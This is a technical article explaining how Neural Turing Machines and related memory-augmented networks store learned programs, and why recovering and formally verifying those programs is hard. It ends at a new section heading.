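# Reading the programs learned by neural networks with external memory

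## How a network with external memory works and where its program is stored

A memory-augmented network is a neural network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. Researchers train it on examples of a task, such as unsorted lists paired with sorted ones, and it then carries out the task step by step on new data. In that loose sense it has learned a program, but nobody wrote the program and no source code for it exists. To recover a readable version, or to judge someone else's attempt, one needs to know what the network does at each step and which of its parts store the program.

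The standard example is the Neural Turing Machine (NTM), which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced at Google DeepMind in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). It is named after Alan Turing's theoretical computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Earlier recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, had to store everything they remembered in that state. In the most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), the number of weights grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so adding memory made the network much larger. An NTM's memory can grow without adding weights. For copying a sequence, the smallest NTM in the 2014 experiments had 17,162 parameters, compared with 1,352,969 for the LSTM.

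### Controller, memory and heads

The memory is a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. Each row is a memory cell that holds a vector of $M$ numbers; the 2014 experiments used 128 cells of 20 numbers. The controller is an ordinary neural network. At every step it receives the current input and what the machine last read from memory, and it emits an output and several groups of numbers that specify the next reads and writes. Graves and colleagues call the set of output units that produces each group a "head", after the head that moves along Turing's tape.

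A digital computer reads by naming one address. That does not suit gradient descent, the training method that nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the error, because an address cannot change by a small amount. The NTM therefore touches every cell at once, in different degrees. Each head has a weighting $w_t$, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with $w_t(i)$ giving the strength of its contact with cell $i$ at step $t$. A read returns the weighted sum of the rows:

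$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

Suppose three cells contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the weighting is 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The read returns (0.9, 0.1), which is mostly the first cell with a little of the second. An operation that blends discrete choices in proportion to their probabilities is called a soft operation.

Writing takes two stages. The head emits an erase vector $e_t$, with elements between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. The erasure comes first:

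$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t]$$

$$M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

The multiplication runs element by element, so a head can change only part of a cell. With several write heads, the erasures can be applied in any order, and so can the additions. A write replaces the old value completely only where the weighting and the erase element both equal one. For example, if an element has value 0.8, the weighting is 0.9, the erase element is practically 1 and the add element is 0.2, the erasure leaves 0.08 and the addition contributes 0.18. The element ends up at 0.26, where a conventional computer would have stored 0.2. Some residue of old data is normal in an NTM, so anyone translating its behaviour into ordinary assignments has to decide when that residue is small enough to ignore.

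### How a head arrives at its weighting

Four operations produce the weighting, always in the same order. Each takes its settings from the controller at that step.

The head begins with a content match. It emits a key vector $k_t$, which the machine compares with every cell by cosine similarity $K$ (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 if they point the same way). A positive number $\beta_t$, the key strength, controls how sharply the best match wins:

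$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[k_t, M_t(j)])}$$

With two cells whose similarities to the key are 1 and 0, a strength of 1 gives the better match a weight of about 0.73, and a strength of 5 gives it about 0.99.

Next comes interpolation with the weighting the same head had one step earlier. A gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

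At $g_t = 1$ the head goes wherever the content match points. At $g_t = 0$ it ignores content and stays where it was.

The shift then moves the result along the memory. The head emits a distribution $s_t$ over the permitted shifts, for instance one cell back, no move and one cell forward, and the machine applies it to the whole weighting:

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i - j)$$

The indices wrap around, so the cell after the last is the first. Any indecision in $s_t$ smears the focus. If the three shifts have weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a weighting that sat entirely on one cell has a peak of 0.8 after one step, 0.66 after two and 0.56 after three. Sharpening, the last operation, counteracts this by raising every element to a power $\gamma_t \geq 1$ and rescaling:

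$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}$$

With $\gamma_t = 2$, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become roughly 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

The combination lets a head find a cell by its contents, jump to the neighbour of a cell found that way, or move through memory one cell at a time. Graves and colleagues found a built-in shift essential for some forms of generalisation, although content matching alone would suffice in principle, since a cell could include its own address among its contents. They give the example of a procedure for $x \times y$, which has to fetch $x$ and $y$ whatever their values are, and so needs to find them by location.

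The controller acts on memory only through a small set of numbers. If each cell holds 20 numbers and three shifts are permitted, a read head needs 26 numbers per step (20 for the key, three for the shift, and one each for strength, gate and sharpening). A write head needs the same 26 plus 40 more for its erase and add vectors.

### Recurrent and feedforward controllers

The controller can be recurrent, usually an LSTM, or feedforward, with no internal state. *Neural Turing Machines* compares a recurrent controller to a processor with registers, where the memory matrix corresponds to RAM and the hidden state holds working values between steps. A feedforward controller has to put anything it will need later into the memory matrix. This makes its operation easier to follow, because the reads and writes reveal more of it. However, the number of heads limits what a feedforward controller can compute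 at once. With one read head it can only transform single vectors, and it needs two heads to combine two vectors. On the sorting task, the feedforward version needed eight heads for its best performance. Being able to explain the network afterwards is a reason to accept this limit.

### What training changes

The network is trained only on inputs and their target outputs, and nobody specifies which memory cell to use or when to shift. For copying, the input was a sequence of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, and the target was the same sequence. The network received no further input while producing it. Backpropagation carries the output error back through every read, write and addressing operation to the controller's weights, which gradient descent then adjusts.

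Before each new sequence, the experimenters reset the memory, the last read vectors and the controller's state to fixed starting values, so no data carries over from one sequence to the next. Only the weights persist, and they must therefore contain whatever the network has learned about how to copy.

The memory's starting values can also be learned. In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) compared starting the memory with a constant of $10^{-6}$, with random numbers, and with values learned along with the weights, which adds 2,560 parameters for a memory of 128 by 20. The constant start trained fastest on all three tasks they tried, and on copying it was about 3.5 times as fast as the learned one. It also makes the network easier to interpret, since a learned starting memory could hold part of the procedure. Even in their preferred version, the initial read vectors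 and weightings were learned, so a full account of such a network has to include them.

The results support, within limits, calling the learned behaviour a procedure. An NTM trained on sequences of up to 20 vectors copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, whereas the LSTM deteriorated quickly beyond 20. At length 120, the NTM duplicated one vector, which shifted every later vector back by one place. In a harder task, where the input also specified a number of repetitions, the NTM could continue past the ten repetitions it had seen in training, but it lost count and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh, which a correct loop would not do. Plots of memory use suggested a recognisable copying algorithm, but the weights only approximate it.

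### In what sense the result is a program

A Turing machine gives the word a precise meaning. Its program is the transition function, a rule that takes the machine's current state and the symbol under the head and returns a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, map this onto memory-augmented networks: the controller's states play the part of the machine's states, the vectors read from memory play the part of symbols, and the controller network is the transition function. Written out, with $\theta$ for the weights, $x_t$ for the input, $h_t$ for the controller's state, $y_t$ for the output and $\xi_t$ for the numbers sent to the heads,

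$$(y_t, \xi_t, h_t) = f_\theta(x_t, r_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$$

The equations for reading, writing and addressing are the same for every task. A network that copies and a network that sorts differ only in the parameters $\theta$ and in settings such as the number of heads, so $f_\theta$ is the program.

A conventional computer stores its program in memory as separate instructions, each with an address, and a control unit fetches and executes them one after another. A programmer can find the instruction that advances a pointer and change it without altering the others. An NTM has no separate instruction for this. Its head advances by one cell when the controller outputs a shift distribution with most of its probability on +1, and the same network weights that produce this output also produce the keys, gates and erase vectors at every step. Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017), in *Using Program Induction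 to Interpret Transition System Dynamics*, describe programs learned this way as encoded in the controller's parameters and, in general, not easily interpretable.

*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) illustrates what is missing with a simple example. Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100. That fits squaring, but Alice cannot tell whether Bob has learned the rule or a close approximation to it, and more test questions can make her more confident but never certain. If Bob says $P(x) = x^2$, she can stop asking. A trained NTM, like Bob when he answers 100, gives an output without stating the rule that produced it.

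Le and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving the network a literal stored program. Their design adds a second memory whose entries are sets of weights for the part of the controller that drives the heads. At each step the network blends these entries into the weights it will use. On a version of the copying task with longer training sequences, using two entries reduced the average error on still longer test sequences from 16.04 bits to 0.02. In the repeated-copying task, the entries took on roughly separate roles, with one dominating while the input arrived and the other doing most of the sequential reading during output. Storing programs in memory usefully lets the network switch between them, but it does little to help a reader, because each entry is a matrix of weights as hard to read as the original controller.

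### Two successors

The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) is the direct successor to the NTM. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes a controller and memory of the same general kind, with added records of which cells are in use and the order in which the network wrote to them. These records let the network free cells and retrace a sequence forwards or backwards. As in the NTM, the program is stored in the controller's weights. After training on random graphs, the DNC could answer route questions about the London Underground. The accompanying Nature paper, *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), also reports a DNC that learned to solve a block puzzle by reinforcement, that is, from scores instead of correct answers.

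*Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) departs further from the NTM by giving the controller 14 fixed modules with known behaviour, such as READ, WRITE, ADD and LESS-THAN, and a few registers that hold integers. The controller is the only trainable part. At each step it outputs a wiring diagram that specifies which registers or module results feed each module, and which results go back into the registers. During training, each of these choices is a weighted blend of the options. Afterwards, one can discretise the machine by replacing each blend with its most probable option, and on the easier tasks the discretised machine gave exactly the same answers. A reader can then identify the individual operations, but the rule that selects them is still a neural network. In differentiable interpreters of the kind specified in *TerpreT* (Gaunt, 2016), gradient descent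 adjusts the source code itself.

### Pure functions and immutable data

Proposals for making learned programs readable often borrow two ideas from functional programming, a style that builds programs out of functions in the mathematical sense. A pure function is one whose result depends only on its arguments and which changes nothing else; JAX's *Glossary of terms*, from the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, defines it in nearly the same way. In Python:

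```python
def next_cell(i, n):
    return (i + 1) % n
```

Given 3 and 128, this function returns 4, whatever the program has done before. If it added one to a counter stored elsewhere, its result would depend on how many times it had been called.

Immutable data are values that nothing can overwrite once they exist. To "change" one, a program builds a new value beside it:

```python
a = (1, 2, 3)
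b = a + (4,)    # b is a new tuple; a is still (1, 2, 3)
```

Python tuples enforce this by raising an error on any assignment to `a[0]`. Ordinary lists allow such assignments, but Loyola University Chicago's teaching text *Immutable Data and Pure Cores* recommends building new lists anyway. It also points out that no useful program can consist entirely of pure functions, because something has to read the input and print the result.

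An NTM's controller can erase and replace the contents of memory cells, so a reader has to know the step to know what a cell means. Cell 7, for example, might hold a key at step 10 and a count at step 30. This is true even though each step of an NTM is a pure function, meaning that the same weights, memory, state and input always give the same output and the same new memory. Penkov and Ramamoorthy observe more generally that the computational graphs behind neural networks are compositions of pure functions. Arrays in JAX are also always immutable, according to JAX's *Quickstart*, so an NTM written in JAX creates a new memory matrix at each step, but the learned procedure can still reuse a cell for a different purpose.

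### External memory in 2025 and 2026

Few people now train NTMs for practical work, but external memory is widely used with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on a limited window of recent text, and its knowledge is otherwise fixed once training ends. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (Omidi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives these two limits as the main reasons for adding memory, and finds a shift from static caches towards memories that adapt while the model runs. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) traces the development from the NTM and DNC, through memory layers inside transformers, to agents that manage their own memory stores.

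According to *TF-Engram* (2026), the most widely used form of external memory is retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents from an outside collection and supplies them to the model. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) describes another common arrangement, which keeps recent material in full and older material in compressed form. Some designs stay close to the NTM's equations. *Tensor Cache* (2026), for example, updates a memory matrix $A$ by $A \leftarrow \lambda A + \eta\,(k \otimes v)$, which fades the old contents and adds a new association between a key $k$ and a value $v$. The fading applies to the whole matrix at a rate fixed after training, whereas an NTM's controller sets an erase vector for particular cells at each step.

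External memories differ in how much of a learned procedure they involve. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scales a memory module called Engram to a model of 27 billion parameters. Engram uses a fixed hash of the last few tokens to determine which entries of a large table the model looks up. Training fills the table, and nothing writes to it afterwards. Because the addressing is fixed, the only learned procedure to decipher is a gate that controls how much of each entry gets through.

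In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) trained small transformers, and fine-tuned the older language model GPT-2, to emit commands that read or write a numbered memory entry. On the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit), the models store solved subproblems and fetch them when they recur, and their advantage over models without the memory grows with the size of the problem. Each memory access appears as readable text. The researchers had to supply the procedure by training the models on worked traces generated from pseudocode, whereas an NTM is trained only on inputs and outputs. The rule for when to emit a command is still in the transformer's weights.

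## What a readable program lets you ask and check

In *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction*, the longer version of their workshop paper, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) write that it is hard to ask counterfactual questions about a program stored in a controller's weights, or to apply model checking to it. Counterfactual questions are about what the system would have done if a variable, an input or a component had been different. Model checking automatically tests whether every state or run that a system can reach satisfies a stated property. Both matter most when a learned model makes decisions inside a robot or another machine, because the designer then cares about situations that nobody has observed yet. Their solution was the π-machine, which fits a separate readable program to recorded behaviour.

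The same two demands are a fair standard for any program recovered from a network. A listing that meets neither does little more than describe past runs, even if it looks like code.

### The copy program as a transition system

Both kinds of question can be stated precisely for a labelled transition system. This consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $\delta: S \times A \to S$, which gives the next state for each state and action. A run begins in some state $s_1$ and continues by

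$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, a_t)$$

In Penkov and Ramamoorthy's version an action can carry numerical parameters, so "accelerate by $\theta$" is one action with many settings.

Copying a sequence is a small enough task to work through in full. *Neural Turing Machines* summarises the trained copying network in a few lines of pseudocode, which the researchers inferred from plots of its memory use. In Python, with `N` for the number of memory cells, it looks like this:

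```python
def copy(inputs, N=128):
    memory = [None] * N
    head = 0
    for v in inputs:
        memory[head] = v
        head = (head + 1) % N
    head = 0
    outputs = []
    for _ in inputs:
        outputs.append(memory[head])
        head = (head + 1) % N
    return outputs
```

The second loop in the original never ends, but this one stops after producing as many vectors as it received. The `%` makes the head wrap around from cell 127 to cell 0, as an NTM's head does.

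A state of this program has three parts: the phase (writing or reading), the head position $h$ and the memory contents $m$. There are three actions, which we can call store, rewind and fetch. Storing a vector $v$ gives

$$\delta\big((\text{writing}, h, m),\ \text{store}(v)\big) = \big(\text{writing},\ (h+1) \bmod N,\ m[h \mapsto v]\big)$$

where $m[h \mapsto v]$ is the old memory with $v$ placed in cell $h$. Rewinding switches the phase to reading and sets $h$ to 0. Fetching outputs the contents of cell $h$ and moves the head on by one.

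### Asking what would have happened

A counterfactual question is about how a run would differ if we changed the starting state, an action or $\delta$ itself and kept everything else fixed.

A reader can work out from the listing, without running it, how a program that correctly copied 100 vectors would have behaved with only 64 memory cells. Only the $N$ in $\delta$ changes. Vectors 1 to 64 fill the memory, and vectors 65 to 100 then go into cells 0 to 35, replacing vectors 1 to 36. The output therefore starts with vectors 65 to 100 in place of the first 36, continues correctly with vectors 37 to 64, then wraps around and gives vectors 65 to 100 again, this time in the right positions. So the first 36 outputs are wrong. More generally, for any length $L$ between $N$ and $2N$, the first $L - N$ outputs are wrong.

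You can also find out what a line does by removing it. Without the second `head = 0`, the program reads cells 20 to 39 when given 20 vectors, and those cells are all empty. With exactly 128 vectors, the head has already wrapped around to cell 0, so removing the line changes nothing. Someone who tested only that length might conclude that the line was useless.

An experimenter can partly answer the question about 64 cells by running the trained network with a smaller memory, since its weights do not fix the number of cells. But each run gives the answer for only one input, not a rule for the others. The answer may also differ from the program's, because a content match divides by a sum over all cells and so changes when there are fewer of them. The question about the missing line is harder to answer, because the network has no separate component for rewinding, just as it has none for advancing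 the head.

### Checking a property of every run

A copying program should never overwrite a cell before reading it. We can check this by adding a flag for each cell to the state. Storing a vector in a cell raises its flag, and fetching the vector lowers it. The program breaks the rule if it ever stores into a cell whose flag is already up.

A model checker starts from the initial state, applies every action the program could take there, records the new states, and repeats this from each of them until it finds a violation or no new states remain. It finds no violation for sequences of up to 128 vectors. With 129, the program writes the last vector to cell 0, overwriting the first vector before it has been read. The checker reports this failure and the run that produced it, which is 129 store actions in a row. The program's output then has vector 129 in the first position and is otherwise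 correct.

The search is small because the program never examines the vectors it copies. There are $2^{1024}$ sequences of 128 eight-bit vectors, but the checker can ignore the vectors' contents and follow only the phase, the head and the flags. That leaves 258 states: the initial one, one after each of the 128 stores, one after rewinding and one after each of the 128 fetches.

In this case the search is unnecessary. After $i$ stores the head is at cell $i \bmod N$, so the next store overwrites an unread vector exactly when $i \geq N$. The program therefore obeys the rule if and only if $L \leq N$, for any memory size $N$. Tests could never establish this for every $N$, and they can also miss the fault when it occurs. With random eight-bit vectors, one sequence in 256 at length 129 has identical first and last vectors, so its output is still correct.

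Some properties concern the order of events in a run, for example, that the program eventually reads every vector it stores. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give a typical requirement for a controller: a variable that reaches a critical threshold must soon fall below it again.

### Why the same check on the weights is hard

In the network that learned to copy, the memory alone holds 2,560 real numbers (128 cells of 20), and each head has a weighting of another 128. In 32-bit arithmetic, that memory has $2^{81,920}$ possible settings. A checker could ignore the memory's contents when checking the program, but it can't do so for the network. According to *Neural Turing Machines*, the network jumps back to the start of the sequence by matching content, so the stored vectors can affect where the head goes.

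It is also unclear how to state the property, because the network has no variable called `head` and no flag for an unread cell. An NTM's weightings can at least be inspected, so one could define overwriting as erasing more than 90% of a cell in one write before a read has put most of its weight there. But the result may depend on the choice of 90% as the threshold. For example, ten writes that each erase 10% of a cell leave only about 35% of the original vector, yet none of them would count as overwriting.

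This problem arises even in tiny networks. Bollig compares two that have the same structure, with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and returns 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. One can prove that the first network computes the maximum. For the second, one could at best prove that the output stays within some tolerance over some range of inputs, and the person checking would have to choose both the tolerance and the range.

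Finally, a run can be any length. Copying 128 vectors takes 257 steps, counting the end marker, and the controller acts at each one. Checking all sequences of up to 20 vectors does not show what happens at length 21. For the readable program, one fact about the loop, that the head is at $i \bmod N$ after $i$ stores, covered every length. To cover every length for a network, one has to find a comparable fact about its continuous state.

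### What verifiers of recurrent networks can do

Formal verification of recurrent networks exists on a small scale. Most tools prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change how the network classifies it. The older general method is unrolling, which copies the network for each time step and passes the result to a verifier for feedforward networks. For $n$ memory units (neurons that carry a value to the next step) and $t$ steps, unrolling adds $(t-1) \cdot n$ nodes, and worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

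Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Their example is a network with one memory unit, which at each step adds the input to the stored value and replaces a negative result with zero. If all inputs lie between −3 and 3, the output cannot reach 16 within five steps. The stored value is zero at the first step and grows by at most 3 per step, so at step $t$ it is at most $3(t-1)$. The output is then at most $3t$, which is 15 at step five.

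Their tool, RnnVerify, searches for linear bounds of this kind automatically. They tried it on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers of two to eight memory units each, over at most 20 steps. It proved robustness in 67% of 2,850 queries. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The remaining queries were inconclusive because either the network was vulnerable or the bounds were too loose to prove it robust. On a smaller network, RnnVerify settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while an unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. In the same year, Ryou, Chen and colleagues certified classifiers for speech, images and motion-sensor data by enclosing the neurons' possible values in polyhedra (*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020).

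More recent work is more precise, but the networks are still small. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, used hidden layers of 16 to 128 units and sequences of 8 to 45 steps. Where the bounds are too loose, their method picks an influential neuron, splits its range of values into two cases and tries to prove each separately. This helps much less on longer sequences. For networks with 64 tanh units that read images as sequences, splitting certified 30 of the 50 inputs on which the simpler method had failed at 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. The tests on LSTMs, a common choice of NTM controller, went no further than 32 units and seven steps, where splitting certified 8 of 50 such inputs. When the method fails to certify an input, the network may or may not be robust there. In the worst case, the number of cases grows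 exponentially.

Exact answers are possible for still smaller systems. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute all the states that a network can reach from a given set, and all the starting states that lead to a given target. The backward calculation comes close to answering a counterfactual question by identifying which starting points would have ended in an unsafe region. Every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative adds a yes-or-no variable to the calculation. Their main example follows two carts for five steps, controlled by a network with recurrent layers of four and eight units.

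The NTM that learned to copy has a controller of 100 units and takes 41 steps on the longest sequences in its training range, involving all 2,560 memory values. These verifiers are designed for recurrent networks without an external memory, and they mostly prove that a classification is stable, which is a much weaker property than copying correctly at every length.

### Limits that hold for any verifier

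Some of the difficulty is mathematical, and better engineering will not remove it. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks (whose neurons replace negative values with zero) that have at most four neurons per layer and take their own output as their next input. They ask whether such a network can get from one region of values to another. If the problem's description is at least as long as the number of steps allowed, the question is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If the step limit is written in binary, so that a short description can allow a vast number of steps, the question is NEXP-complete and provably has no polynomial-time solution. With no step limit it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such network.

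The proof builds, for any Turing machine, a network that simulates it. A single number can hold the whole tape if each 0 is written as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape "10", for example, becomes 0.31 in base 4, or 0.8125 in decimal. Even a very narrow network can therefore store unlimited data in a continuous state. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification depends on the number of steps and not on the width.

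Someone who recovers a program from a network will want to know whether the two are equivalent. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether two single-layer ReLU recurrent networks assign the same probabilities to all strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) shows that the same is true in a case closer to ours, where a recurrent network is compared with a finite automaton, a readable machine with a fixed number of states. Even checking equivalence only on strings up to a given length takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof for limited lengths uses a one-state automaton that stops with probability one half after each symbol. The network does the same while simulating a Turing machine, and behaves differently only if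 that machine halts, so the two could agree on every string up to length one million and differ on a string one symbol longer.

These theorems are about whole classes of networks and assume exact arithmetic. A particular network may be easy to verify, like the one with a single memory unit, and a network on a real computer has a finite but enormous number of states. But an external memory does not make the general problem easier. A controller that ignores its memory is an ordinary recurrent network, so a method that worked for all memory-augmented networks with ReLU controllers would also have to solve the undecidable cases.

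One way around this is to check a readable substitute for the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) combines finite automaton extraction with model checking, so the property being checked guides the extraction. The result applies to the network only as far as the substitute matches it.

### Four grades of success

A check that is correct for a recovered program can be misleading about the network it substitutes for. The copy program passes the overwriting check at length 120 and copies the sequence perfectly, but the actual network duplicated a vector at that length. A recovered program's fidelity is how closely it matches its network, including on changed or unusual inputs. It helps to distinguish four grades of fidelity.

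The lowest grade is agreement on tests, which means the program and the network give the same outputs on new inputs of the kind used in training. The copy program reaches this grade easily, but so would many wrong programs. For example, a program that used only the first 20 cells would match the copy program on every sequence in the training range.

The next grade is agreement on longer or unusual inputs. The Neural GPU shows that a model can pass its tests and still fall far short of this. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced it in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) as a more parallel alternative to the NTM. It places the whole input in a grid of numbers and repeatedly updates the grid with the same learned operation. They trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best models made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Only a few of the 729 models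 trained for each task did this well, but those few appeared to have learned the algorithms.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, then tried inputs that random sampling almost never produces. Their models added more than 99% of long random numbers correctly but typically failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 bits, as it does when one adds 1 to a long row of ones. The chance that a carry travels $k$ places in a random binary sum is about $2^{-k}$, or one in a million for 20 places. By that estimate, at most about one in 500 random sums of 2,000-bit numbers contains such a carry, so the long tests were hardly more demanding than the short ones in how far a carry had to travel.

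Training on difficult examples did not remove the problem. Models trained on 20-digit numbers with long carries usually managed a carry of 20 places but not one of 30. Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 random starting points. Of the resulting models, 94% began to fail more often than not at carries of seven to nine digits, and the best one reached that point at 112 digits. A multiplication model could get 2 × 2 right but get it wrong with 99 zeros in front of each 2, and one model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way.

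If someone had examined such a network and recovered the addition method taught in schools, the program and the network would have agreed on random numbers more than 99% of the time, but the program would have misdescribed how the network handles a long carry. In a written program, a reader can find the line that computes the carry and prove by induction that it works at every position. Kant notes that nobody can identify a group of parameters in the Neural GPU that does the carrying.

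A program can match a network's output on every input and still wrongly predict what happens when something inside the network is changed. Suppose one copying program fills the memory from cell 0 upwards and another fills it from cell 127 downwards. Their outputs are identical for every sequence of up to 128 vectors. But if cell 0 is erased after a sequence of 20 vectors has been written, the first program loses the first vector and the second loses nothing. Only an experiment that changes something inside the network can show which program describes it.

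The published copy program may well give wrong answers to counterfactual questions. It rewinds by setting `head = 0`, which works whatever the cell contains, so according to the program, erasing the first cell would spoil only one output vector. If the network instead finds the start of the sequence by content, the same erasure could send the head to the wrong place and spoil every output vector. This is easy to test on a trained NTM, and a recovered program needs tests like this before anyone uses it to answer counterfactual questions.

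The highest grade, proved equivalence, requires a proof that the program and the network give the same result for every input in a stated range. If the program will be used to answer counterfactual questions, the proof must also cover every intervention in a stated set. No general procedure can produce such proofs for inputs of unlimited length, but a proof may still be possible for a particular network, especially one designed with the proof in mind. The closest precedent among learned programs is a proof of correctness for recursive neural programs, where recursion leaves few enough cases to check one by one.

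## Why the controller's weights do not read as code

Every parameter of a trained NTM can be inspected, and the smallest copying network has few enough to print, but it is hard to match any part of the printout to a step of a procedure.

### No weights for a single line

A conventional processor keeps the number of the current line in a counter, and that number alone determines the next instruction. An NTM has no such counter, and if its controller is recurrent, each command depends partly on a hidden state shaped by earlier steps. Two steps that a programmer would write as the same line can therefore produce different commands.

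Suppose a single hidden unit with value $h$ makes the head advance with probability $1/(1+e^{-4h})$. The probability is 0.98 if earlier inputs have left $h$ at 1, and 0.12 if they have left it at −0.5. The weights, the current input and the read vector are the same in both cases, so a translation of this step as "advance the head" needs a condition about the past. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, gave this as their reason for not using a recurrent controller, since the same place in the program could lead to different commands and the weights would no longer match lines of the program.

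Language models can now read some small networks directly from their weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, and the model identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment and found that how deeply a model could read a network depended on where the weights came from.

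Astra can also write weights. The Breakout network it wrote uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and some are as large as 1,000, so its units act as on/off switches. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each translated this network into Python without running it, and both translations gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. In a network trained on the same game by reinforcement learning, almost no weights are zero, and the median weight size is 0.08. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra could work out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but it concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the "no-op" action. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap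 of the first layer, because each weight in that layer belongs to a known square of the board.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found similar results with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but showed no sign of following the computation through the middle. When Ahmed rearranged one network's output labels, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the dataset's usual order and got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong.

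Neither study tried to read a network with an external memory, which should be harder. An NTM's controller receives a read vector of 20 numbers whose meaning depends on training, so a reader can't map its first-layer weights onto a known board. The same weights also act at every step, so a reader would have to follow their effects across all the steps.

### Data in two places

A line of code acts on variables, and a reader has to know where they are stored. In an NTM with a recurrent controller, a value may be in a memory cell, in the hidden state, or partly in each.

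In *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018) trained ten NTMs with LSTM controllers to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors. Some never learned the task properly, but all of these still produced partly correct copies without reading the cells they had written. The controller's own 128 units had carried the correct parts. Someone who looked only at the memory operations would see unused writes and outputs with no apparent source.

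Their remedy was to let the hidden state steer the heads but keep it out of the output. In the simpler of their two versions, the controller computes

$$h'_t = \varphi(W_x x_t + W_r r_{t-1} + b)$$

$$h_t = \varphi(W_x x_t + W_r r_{t-1} + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Only $h_t$ includes the previous hidden state, and it goes to the heads. The output depends on $h'_t$ and what the heads have just read. This adds no parameters, and all ten NTMs with the LSTM version learned to copy.

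The data now have to pass through memory, where an observer can see them. But the commands to the heads still depend on $h_t$, so the program is no easier to divide into lines. The change also doesn't guarantee a tidy memory. On the task of reversing a sequence, NTMs with the simpler version tended to learn a poor solution, writing to several cells at every step and reading from only one.

Values kept in the hidden state must be decoded before anyone can read them. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studies ordinary recurrent networks trained on repeated copying and finds that the stored variables overlap in the hidden state. For example, suppose two units store $x + y$ and $x - y$. If $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, the units contain 4 and 2, neither of which is the value of $x$ or $y$. Half the sum of the two units gives $x$ and half their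 difference gives $y$, but a reader has to know to try those combinations. The paper calculates suitable combinations for trained networks, provided they store variables in the way its theory describes. Memory cells can be just as hard to read, because a controller may write values in a code that only it can use.

### Several runs at once

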